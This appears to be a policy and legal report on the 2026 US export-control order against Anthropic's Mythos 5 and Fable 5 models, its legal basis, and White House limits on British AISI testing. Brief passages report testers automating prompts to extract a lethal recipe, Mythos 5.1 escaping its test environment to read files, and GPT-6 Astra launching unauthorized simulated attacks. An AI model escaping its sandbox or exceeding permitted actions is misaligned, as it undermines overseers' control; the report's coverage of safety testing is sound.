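Some of the first people affected by the order worked for the US government. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reports that analysts in parts of the NSA lost the model. According to an American official, the agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses, also lost Mythos 5, which they had received through Project Glasswing. The agency may have kept older versions under separate arrangements.

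Companies that used the models for security work also lost access to them. On June 14, security and technology executives, including people from Google, Adobe and Nvidia, asked Lutnick in an open letter to lift the restrictions. Reuters counted more than 80 signatures, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) put the number above 100. The executives wrote that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it.

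The order applied to foreign testers as well as foreign customers, and it made no exception for AISI, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, reportedly asked for an exemption for British people and companies, and the administration refused. An official told the New York Post that exempting even a close ally would be "completely illogical". The difficulty of checking nationality might justify refusing an exemption for everyone in Britain, but it does not explain why the administration did not exempt a single, well-known government institute. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out foreign AI safety institutes weakens the evidence that governments would need in a shared crisis.

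The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said that the loss of Mythos and Fable showed the danger of relying too heavily on certain models. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. The European Union lost access to Mythos just after being offered it.

Some foreign efforts to build alternatives were under way before the order. In early June, the EU had announced a plan to reduce its dependence on foreign technology. In Britain, a group that includes the defense companies BAE Systems and Babcock announced that it would design a "fully sovereign" advanced model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British security think tank RUSI, argues that the shutdown strengthened the push for alternatives by showing that allies can lose access to a model overnight.

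Alex Stamos, who wrote the executives' open letter, told The Verge that companies were also signing backup contracts with suppliers outside the United States. But they had few equally good alternatives. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, expected Chinese models to be an attractive backup for some purposes. He also thought no other country was close enough to the United States in data centers or chip production to make the administration reconsider. If he is right, allies could resent their dependence for years before they can end it.

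### The exemptions of June 26

Anthropic's technical staff arrived in Washington on the weekend after the order. By Tuesday, June 16, a first round of talks had ended without a deal, but the two sides kept talking almost daily.

Lutnick's second letter, dated June 26, went to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, rather than to Amodei. He wrote that the talks had made "significant progress" and that suitable safeguards were now in place for certain trusted partners. He removed the Mythos 5 license requirement for the organizations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. The listed organizations were all American, and Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that there were more than 100, including large companies and government agencies.

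Lutnick's use of a list of organizations avoided the problem that had caused the shutdown. Anthropic no longer had to know each user's nationality, only which organization the user worked for. A French engineer at a listed American company could use Mythos 5 again, but the French government's security experts could not, and AISI also remained without access.

Fable 5 stayed under the full restrictions, although it was the version with stronger safeguards. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick reserving the right to change the list of organizations "at any time". Axios also said it was unclear how Anthropic had resolved the concerns that led to the order.

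### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was back online worldwide the next day. According to news organizations that saw his third letter, Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity to the government (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

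Anthropic gave more detail in its own announcement. It had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, at the cost of refusing more harmless requests from programmers. It also promised to:

- give government testers earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with the safeguards and help from its own staff;
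- tell the government quickly about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, and share its reports on hostile users before publishing them;
- provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- work with the government and other developers on a voluntary industry standard.

It is hard to tell how many of these promises the government won by shutting the models down, because Anthropic had worked with American officials on testing for nearly two years and described the list as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. Only the new classifier clearly addressed the complaint about Fable 5. The other promises mostly give the US government more and earlier evidence about Anthropic's models. Anthropic made no comparable promises to foreign governments in the announcement, although it hoped that the arrangement might become a template for international coordination.

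The government kept its power to repeat the order. The law firm Spencer Fane's analysis *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) quotes Lutnick's warning that Commerce could reimpose the license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Lutnick did not define either condition or promise Anthropic notice, a hearing or an appeal. The exact terms of the commitments are not public, so a foreign government that relies on an Anthropic model cannot judge how close the company is to breaking them.

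A lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government wondered why any company would volunteer for government testing if a disputed result could lead to a shutdown. But refusing had also become riskier. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the voluntary process in Trump's executive order.

Anthropic's conduct after June 30 suggests that official permission still mattered after the legal requirement ended. The company no longer needed a license to give the foreign members of Project Glasswing access to Mythos 5. But in the post announcing the end of the controls, it said it was still coordinating with the government on when to restore their access.

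## Whether export law reaches the use of a model over the internet

Anthropic obeyed the June 12 letter within hours, without testing whether the Commerce Department had the power to issue it. The letter required a license for "sending or taking" either model out of the United States and for "release of the model" to a foreign person. But a customer who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer, and the weights stay on the developer's servers. Under the EAR, BIS can require a license for that exchange only if it is an export.

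The order had a firmer basis where it covered Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights. Giving a foreign employee that kind of access is probably a release, as even the skeptical Harvard Law Review essay accepts. It is less clear whether letting customers and outside testers use the model is a release.

### The two provisions in the letter

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of ECRA and concerns emerging technologies essential to national security. It lets the Commerce Secretary control them through interim measures, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export" (FindLaw). Congress therefore expected BIS to send letters of this kind.

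However, the power covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which requires several agencies to identify the technology jointly. They must consider how far other countries have developed it and whether a control would limit its spread, and the public must have a chance to comment. Commerce sent its letter without public warning or interagency review. Four House members wrote to Lutnick on June 18 to ask on what basis he claimed authority to bypass the process (Office of Rep. Liccardo). The statute allows interim controls only on technology that the agencies have already identified, which weighs against any argument that he could use them because the case was too urgent to wait.

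The second provision, 15 CFR § 744.22, lets BIS require a license for "specific exports" when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* defines its terms narrowly. A military-intelligence end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organization of a country's armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. A military-intelligence end use is work on military equipment that supports such an organization. Yet Lutnick required a license for every foreign person in the world.

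Commerce can defend a worldwide license requirement. The provision ties the danger to the listed countries, but it does not expressly limit the requirement to exports going there. A GRU officer could sign up with a Canadian address and an online service might never notice, but a worldwide requirement would keep the officer out.

Under this defense, the list of countries and the word "specific" would have little effect, because almost anything sold online could reach a hostile intelligence service through an intermediary. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that BIS has mostly used is-informed letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for its concern about foreign military intelligence,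 but says a requirement covering every foreign person, regardless of country or use, is unprecedented. Section 4817 does little to support the defense, because it requires the Secretary to consider restricted countries and likely end users when deciding how strict a control should be.

The choice of § 744.22 also affected foreign testers, because its presumption of denial applies even when the applicant wants to serve an ally. The presumption would have counted against any application to restore AISI's access. The only license exception available is a part of GOV that does not include the provision for cooperating governments.

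### Whether an answer releases the model

Both provisions apply only if there is an export. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) asks whether the government thought Anthropic was exporting the model's weights, the act of producing an answer, or the model's capability. The EAR have settled rules for transferring files and technical data, but not for producing an answer or for a model's capability.

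Whether export law applies depends on whether the developer has sent an item out of the country, if the user is abroad, or has released technology or source code, if the user is a foreign person inside the United States. In both cases, the user receives the model's answer but not the model itself.

In its 2016 rule, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*, BIS reasoned that potential access is not a release because it reveals nothing. Some commenters wanted the text to specify that an inspection must "actually" reveal technology, but BIS thought this was already clear. It also explained that the EAR do not control services as such, except in a few cases, including help with missiles or chemical and biological weapons.

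On this view, a developer that answers questions for a fee is providing a service, and a user who never sees the weights or source code has not received a release. But BIS added that it controls technology and software whether or not they are transferred in connection with a service. Export controls could therefore still apply to Fable 5 even if it is a service, because its answers might transfer technology to the user.

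The EAR's treatment of object code also weakens Commerce's position. Giving object code to a foreign person in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The Harvard essay argues that answering questions should likewise not count as a release merely because laborious extraction is possible. This comparison is most useful for a user such as a Canadian in Seattle, because the exclusion covers only deemed exports, and sending object code abroad is an ordinary export. For a Canadian in Toronto, the argument has to rest on the simpler point that Anthropic sent no code at all.

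### Three BIS opinions on cloud computing

BIS had considered remote use of computers and software three times before June 2026. In its 2009 opinion on renting out computing power, it said the provider did not have to ask about its customers' nationality, because the service was outside the EAR. Lutnick's June 2026 order made nationality decisive for every user of two online models.

The 2011 opinion concerned foreign IT staff at a cloud company who might see controlled technology stored by customers. BIS reasoned that the company was not an exporter and so could not make a deemed export. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) objected that someone who shows controlled technology to a foreigner makes a deemed export even if they are not otherwise an exporter. Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) notes that the opinion did not address cloud companies' releases of technology to other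 foreign nationals.

BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) is the closest opinion to the case of an AI model, because it concerned people who use a finished program on someone else's server without downloading it. The user sends in data and receives processed data back, and BIS found that this was not an export of software. The question specifically included foreign government users of certain restricted encryption programs, and BIS saw no basis for requiring a license as long as the program stayed on a server in the United States. If an AI model is software, the same reasoning would let a foreign government's testing institute use one by logging in.

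However, BIS allowed that "there may be export of technology in this context". Its opinions also have limited legal weight. BIS confined the 2009 opinion to the facts the company described, and under the regulations nobody may rely on an advisory opinion as a determination that an item is subject to the EAR. BIS can also change its interpretation. But Mayer Brown points out that all three opinions were still on BIS's website in June 2026 and that companies had widely relied on them. A court would probably expect BIS to explain why it had departed from them, particularly if the new interpretation carried criminal penalties.

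### Copying a model through its answers

Commerce's best argument that use amounts to release is distillation, in which a rival sends a model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The rival never sees the original weights, but its model acquires some of the original's abilities. Anthropic has warned repeatedly that foreign developers, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, have extracted abilities from its models this way. Hoefer mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group might distill Mythos. The report relied on a single source, and Anthropic said officials had never raised the issue.

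Controlling a model's weights but not its answers seems artificial if the answers can transfer much of what makes the model valuable. This is a good argument for some control on distillation, but it does not show that ordinary use is a release. Most users never attempt distillation, so BIS's 2016 position on potential access applies here too. A distiller obtains a large set of examples of the model's behavior and uses them to train different weights.

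The 2016 rule also suggests who would be responsible if distillation did reveal controlled technology. BIS wrote that someone who uses a password to take technology out of a database causes the release, and that the unwitting victim of a hack does not. By analogy, the distiller would need the license. The developer could also be liable if it knew what was happening, which would give it good reason to cut off the suspicious account. This reasoning would not require the developer to cut off a tester who asks a few hundred questions about software flaws.

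### Answers as controlled technology

Rozenshtein suggests that some answers may themselves be technology. This avoids the problem of release, because the user clearly receives the answer. If the answer helps someone develop or use a controlled item, the AI developer may have exported technology without exporting the model. The possibility that BIS left open in 2014 supports this theory.

One objection is that BIS decided in its 2009 opinion that a cloud company was not the exporter when a customer exported the results of its own computing. But that customer supplied both the program and the data, and the company could not see what the customer was running. An AI developer supplies the model that generates the answer and may monitor conversations for misuse, so it has a weaker case that it is not the exporter.

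However, the theory does not fit the June order well. The Harvard essay points out that Lutnick's letter named the two models but did not mention individual answers or identify which controlled items they might help someone build. It also argues that unwritten answers are only potential access. An order based on dangerous answers would need to cover requests for attack code, for example, but could still let users ask for a contract translation.

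Rozenshtein recognizes this difficulty and thinks Commerce would have to defend a blanket ban as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. The argument is plausible for a model whose safeguards have failed badly, but the parties disagreed about whether Anthropic's had. Even if they had, BIS would have to persuade a court that its power to license exports also lets it block a much larger number of exchanges that are not exports.

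The theory is probably Commerce's best basis for a future order, if the order is narrower. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use a public rule to describe the AI models that concern it and place them in a temporary category on the Commerce Control List. Developers would know in advance which models were affected. Such a rule would not settle whether logging in to a model counts as exporting it.

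### Published information and speech

The Harvard essay suggests that the exclusion for published technology and software could plausibly cover Fable 5, because Anthropic had released the model to the general public. But customers received only the model's answers, while its weights and source code remained secret, and selling a model's output does not publish the model. The case for the exclusion is even weaker for Mythos 5, which only vetted organizations could use.

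The exclusion for published information is more useful against the theory that a model's answers are technology. Information that a model repeats from a public textbook is already outside the EAR. But the exclusion does not cover a new attack program that the model writes for one customer unless someone makes the program available to the public.

A second argument comes from sanctions law. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president restrict a wide range of dealings with foreigners, but the Berman Amendment protects "informational materials", such as books and films. According to the Harvard essay, the EAR have no such limit. However, § 4817 bars the Secretary from using that section's powers to control technology described in 50 U.S.C. § 1702(b), the subsection that contains the Berman Amendment. The limit therefore seems to apply to one of the two provisions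 that Lutnick cited.

The protection might still not cover Anthropic's models, because the essay describes it as covering materials that already exist, and a model writes its answers on request. Commerce could also drop § 4817 and rely on § 744.22 alone, which has no such limit.

The outcome of a direct First Amendment challenge would be harder to predict. Hoefer considers it settled since the encryption disputes of the 1990s that the government can control code even when it has no physical form. A model's answers in ordinary language look more like speech than code does, but it is an open question whose speech they are. A court would not have to decide that question if it found that no export had occurred.

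### The Remote Access Security Act

Five months before the order, the House of Representatives had voted to give BIS much of the power that Lutnick, in his letter, assumed it already had. The Remote Access Security Act would amend ECRA to let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their export. The government would first have to find that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the bill, H.R. 2683, passed 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026.

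Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as evidence that BIS lacked the power to control remote access. Congress would have little reason to authorize such controls if "export" already included remote access.

The inference has limits, because a vote in one chamber does not change the law and legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt. In announcing the Senate version, S. 3519, Sen. McCormick's office (2025) said only that ECRA does not "explicitly" address remote access. The sponsors were also mainly concerned with Chinese companies that rent advanced chips through the cloud. Still, the bill is consistent with what BIS had told companies since 2009. Sanctions law supports the same reading. The Treasury Department's restrictions on Russia cover some cloud services, but they rest on IEEPA, which reaches more kinds of dealings than ECRA does.

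After the House vote, the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee (Latham & Watkins). It was still moving through Congress on July 30, 2026, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). BIS has since restricted some rented computing power without the bill. Its November 2026 chip rule put license requirements on the chips and on the data centers that hold them.

Even if the Remote Access Security Act passes, it may not cover the use of an AI model. The Senate version applies to items on the Commerce Control List that foreigners use through cloud infrastructure services, according to PRIA's *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill tracker. General-purpose models no longer have an entry on that list, and a company that sells answers from a model is not clearly renting out infrastructure. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy institute IAPS,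 finds the Senate's definition of cloud infrastructure too narrow even for controlling computing power. The House version covers anything subject to the EAR, so it gives BIS a better chance of controlling the use of models.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

On June 23, while both models were still offline, an Anthropic customer sued the government in federal court in Washington, as reported in The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). The customer, a litigation technology startup called Legion LegalTech, said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

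Legion argued that the order went beyond ECRA and the EAR, because giving someone access to a model over the internet does not release the model. It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials. It asked the judge to vacate the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement (The Next Web, 2026).

Legion's employees in Canada probably strengthen its right to sue. The order did not forbid Anthropic to serve Americans, so the government could argue that Legion's American staff lost access because Anthropic chose to switch the model off for everyone. It could not make that argument about the staff in Canada.

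Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion filed, and no court appears to have ruled on whether the order was legal. Courts usually dismiss a case as moot once the challenged order is withdrawn, because nothing is left to vacate or enjoin. Legion could reasonably argue that the case should continue because Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the requirement, but a judge might prefer to wait for a second order.

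Commerce kept its theory when it eased the restrictions. In his June 26 letter, Lutnick still wrote of exports and "deemed exports" of Mythos 5 to the organizations he was exempting, according to Axios. A developer that receives another letter will again have to choose between complying with a doubtful interpretation and risking prosecution.

### A login or a summary for a UN expert

Suppose BIS sends a developer another letter like the one in June, and a member of the UN Scientific Panel wants evidence about the model named in that letter. Mayer Brown describes two readings of the June letter. Under the broad reading, a developer needs a license whenever a foreign person uses the model remotely. Under the narrow one, BIS is concerned only with a model's ability to produce offensive material, such as attack code.

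Under the broad reading, the developer could not give the expert a login without a license. An American member of the panel could use her own account because she is not a foreign person, but the UN is, so an account held by the UN would need a license. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that the order could also cover any internal tool or automated system that passes a foreign employee's request to the model. If so, the expert could not avoid the license requirement by sending questions through an American university's software.

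Under the narrow reading, the expert would be free to test how well the model handles Swahili or whether it gives biased medical advice. Even this reading would restrict some tests of hacking ability, because a successful test may produce working attack code, and testers often need a version of the model with fewer safeguards to find out what it can do. These tests are among those that matter most to a panel studying serious risks.

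If BIS's older position is still correct, the login is not an export of the model on any of these facts, and the letter cannot make it one. The developer would still have to be careful about the help it gives testers, because BIS wrote in 2009 that unpublished manuals or technical advice on using a cloud service could be technology subject to the EAR. Testers often want such help from a developer's engineers.

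Without a letter, the expert is much less likely to need a license, even on the broad reading, because a general-purpose model is ordinarily EAR99. An expert from an embargoed country could still need one.

Neither reading covers a written summary of results that gives only scores, methods in general terms and a description of what the model did. Such a summary does not let the expert use the model, and it contains no technology. The June letter did not mention findings about the two models.

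If the summary contained technology, the developer could take it outside the EAR by publishing it. Panel members might be able to read a draft first, because BIS extends its rule on manuscripts under review to researchers doing fundamental research. The developer could not use this route for findings it meant to keep confidential.

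## White House requests to hold models back, and the British testers

The White House can ask a developer to hold a model back without statutory authority, and without anyone deciding whether a login counts as an export. Because a request is not an order, a court has nothing to vacate. Requests also leave little public record, so most of what outsiders know about those made in 2026 comes from unnamed officials and people close to the companies.

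### The April objection to more Mythos users

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first version of the model, on April 7, 2026, and gave it to about 50 organizations through Project Glasswing. It then planned to add about 70 more. The White House told Anthropic that it disagreed with the plan, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, which draws on reports by Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal.

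Officials gave two reasons. They worried about misuse, with some grounds, because members of a private online forum had got into the model without permission on the day Anthropic announced it. They also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve 120 organizations without slowing the service for the government, whose users included the NSA. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* reports Anthropic's reply that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional users with the government.

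Anthropic eventually added more organizations than it had first planned. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's announcements page for the model, records that Project Glasswing was extended to about 150 new organizations. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* puts the total in early June at roughly 200, in more than 15 countries. The White House had not stopped the expansion, but by then it had approved a list of the organizations that would get access.

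### The executive order of June 2

President Trump had planned to sign an executive order on advanced AI on May 21 but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects" of it. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) mentions reports that David Sacks and other technology figures had called him beforehand. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its wider release, and some in the industry wanted to cut that to 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The version Trump signed on June 2 allows up to 30 days. It also adds the Commerce Secretary to the officials the responsible agencies must consult.

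The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to set up the review. Agencies were to develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the NSA would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could ask whether a model it was still building qualified. If it did, the developer could give the government early access and then work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would receive the model next.

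No developer has to take part. The section on model review states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) also finds no such requirement in the order. But the disclaimer applies only to that section, and the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. Lutnick's export-control letter to Anthropic ten days later therefore did not contradict the text. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that felt coerced could not sue on the ground that Trump had promised a voluntary process.

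In the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners". That may be much earlier than the model's public release, which some news reports gave as the end of the period. The order does not mention allied governments or foreign testing institutes. If AISI counts as a trusted partner, a developer that follows the framework would give American officials the model first. Otherwise, the order gives the developer no guidance about when to give the British access.

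### OpenAI and GPT-5.6

In late June the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the president, and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Axios' source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" abilities. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model on June 24 with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

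*White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold) reports that OpenAI agreed. On June 26 the company announced that only customers approved by the administration could use the model, which it called GPT-5.6 Sol. Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", and *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes a company statement that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

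*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that OpenAI executives said at a briefing on the day of the announcement that the framework called for by the executive order was not ready. The executive order therefore does not explain why OpenAI complied. Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's shutdown, so it might have agreed anyway. But OpenAI received the request about two weeks after the June 12 order, and Altman was discussing the launch with the official who had signed that order.

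The two sides still described the arrangement differently in July. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays a CNBC report, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the lists of organizations in their early-access programs. But an administration official quoted in Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* said decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". Even if the companies formally make these decisions, they may find it unwise to add a customer whom officials have not approved.

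On August 4 officials met technology leaders to finalize the review process, which was to cover only closed models. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether the White House would ever release the details. Foreign governments had no published rule to consult on their own testers' place in the process.

### How AISI gets access to American models

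AISI has depended on the goodwill of developers since Britain set it up in 2023. Within a few months it began testing models before their release, and in April 2024 it agreed with its American counterpart, now called CAISI, to test models jointly and share model access. Later that year the two institutes tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before deployment. The American government later asked companies to postpone this kind of testing, which it had helped to organize.

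Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that by September 2025 Anthropic had given government researchers models at several stages of development, including versions that the public never saw, and internal security information. The researchers tried to get past early safeguards, and Anthropic used what they found to change its defenses. Testers who first see a model after its launch can still find flaws in its safeguards, but by then customers are using it.

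The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how AISI's testers asked an AI system for instructions for making a lethal mixture at home. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of questions and prompts until it gave them a recipe. In another test, they needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

Developers can limit AISI's work without Washington's involvement. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, AISI found a weakness in its safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

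AISI's test of Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows what the institute can produce when it has access to a model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of result, the first from exercises in which a model must break into a system to find hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

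The second comes from a simulated attack on a company's network, which AISI calls The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, from first surveying the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

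The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could say only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had a way in. The model failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system. In May a newer version of Mythos completed that simulation in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

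Export law does not cover a published report of this kind. But AISI could not have written it without model access, and a request to a developer is enough to end that access.

### The release of Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026. Like the previous pair, they are two versions of one model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the company's tests, rates their hacking abilities as the strongest of any model the company had released. It also reports that one outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity.

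By September 9 the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before the launch, although comparable American organizations had it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the newspaper described this as the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access.

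After September 1, AISI could presumably have used Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but Fable's classifiers block many of the requests needed to test its hacking ability.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at about the same time, and AISI did test that model first. The Cabinet Office mentioned this when reporters asked about Mythos 5.1, and added that AISI was still working closely with its industry partners, "including Anthropic". The public record of AISI's access to leading American models is uneven:

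| Model | When | AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) and o1 | Late 2024 | Before release, jointly with the American institute |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | A version from before release |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Access for hacking tests |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | Tests of the safeguards before release |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Special versions for hacking tests |
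| GPT-6 Astra | Early September 2026 | Before release |
| Mythos 5.1 | September 1, 2026 | None before release |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | September 22, 2026 | Not publicly confirmed |

AISI's exclusion from Mythos 5.1 is particularly hard to explain because it had tested Mythos 5 in July. Ticong points out that AISI was able to do so even though only selected American organizations could use Mythos 5 after the government's review. A general limit to American users therefore does not explain why Anthropic treated the next version differently.

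### What the White House asked for in September

Politico reported on September 24 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, as had the June request to OpenAI. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

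A senior administration official told Politico that the White House wanted to go first "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". The purpose, as Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reports, was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners.

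Later accounts made the request sound stricter. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the White House had "ordered" companies to stop sharing their latest models. The original report describes a request that would expire once American testers had finished. No report cites a legal instrument or a threatened penalty. It is also unclear whether the White House approached developers other than OpenAI and Anthropic. The September reports name only those two, but Butcher's summary of the October reversal includes Google DeepMind among the companies whose models AISI could test again.

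The date of the request is also uncertain. Politico's report came more than three weeks after the release of Mythos 5.1. Butcher and *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, both say that Anthropic restricted AISI's access because of the request or after it. That is possible only if the White House made the request by September 1, or had already told Anthropic informally what it wanted. The official's reference to an existing policy suggests that it may have done so informally.

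According to Politico, Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request. In its launch announcement for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said that only a set of American organizations could use the model, and that it was coordinating with the US government to give more partners at home and abroad access "as quickly as possible". Anthropic would not comment to Politico.

Even less is known about OpenAI's response, and the company declined to comment to Bloomberg. It had given AISI early access to GPT-6 Astra a few weeks before the request. On September 28, AISI published a finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. AISI could still publish critical results about a model it had already tested. The request concerned access to new models, and no report suggests that it covered publishing findings.

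OpenAI and Anthropic had released three other models on September 22, two days before Politico's report. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) treats these as the models covered by the request and counts a second refusal by Anthropic within a month. But Kelly infers this from the report of the request, and neither company had confirmed it when he wrote. AISI may have tested some of these models before anyone asked the companies to wait.

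### The October reversal

On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. American developers could now give Britain early access without "running afoul" of the administration, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters article in The Straits Times. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

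The only reported cause is British lobbying. According to Butcher's summary of the Telegraph report, the change followed behind-the-scenes work by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. The British government had an obvious interest in that account, and no American official has publicly explained the change.

Other things had changed by October 11. AISI announced on October 1 that it had tightened the security of its tests. The administration's approach to AI safety was also shifting. Trump's new AI task force said on October 9 that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Either change could have made it easier to agree to the British request, but no report connects either one to the reversal.

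The administration may have dropped its claim to go first, or it may have kept that claim and agreed only that AISI could test models before their public release. Either way, it removed an objection without instructing anyone to cooperate, so Anthropic and OpenAI remain free to turn AISI away.

It is not established whether AISI tested the models released since then before their launch. As of November 25, its list of publications included no evaluation of a model released since October. That is weak evidence that AISI has been shut out, because it does not always publish at launch. It tested GPT-6 Astra before the model's release but posted about it more than three weeks afterward. Anthropic has since added Mythos 5.2 to its product page, and a statement from either side about who tested it would show whether the reversal affected the kind of model that AISI missed in September.

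### Why AISI did not get Mythos 5.1

British officials suspected protectionism. They feared that American developers were becoming more protective of their technology, according to the Financial Times, as cited in Kelly (2026), *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The phrase "because they're American companies" supports their suspicion, as does the administration's refusal in June to exempt even a close ally from the export order. According to Kommersant, Trump had also said that "globalist" organizations should not interfere in the development of American models.

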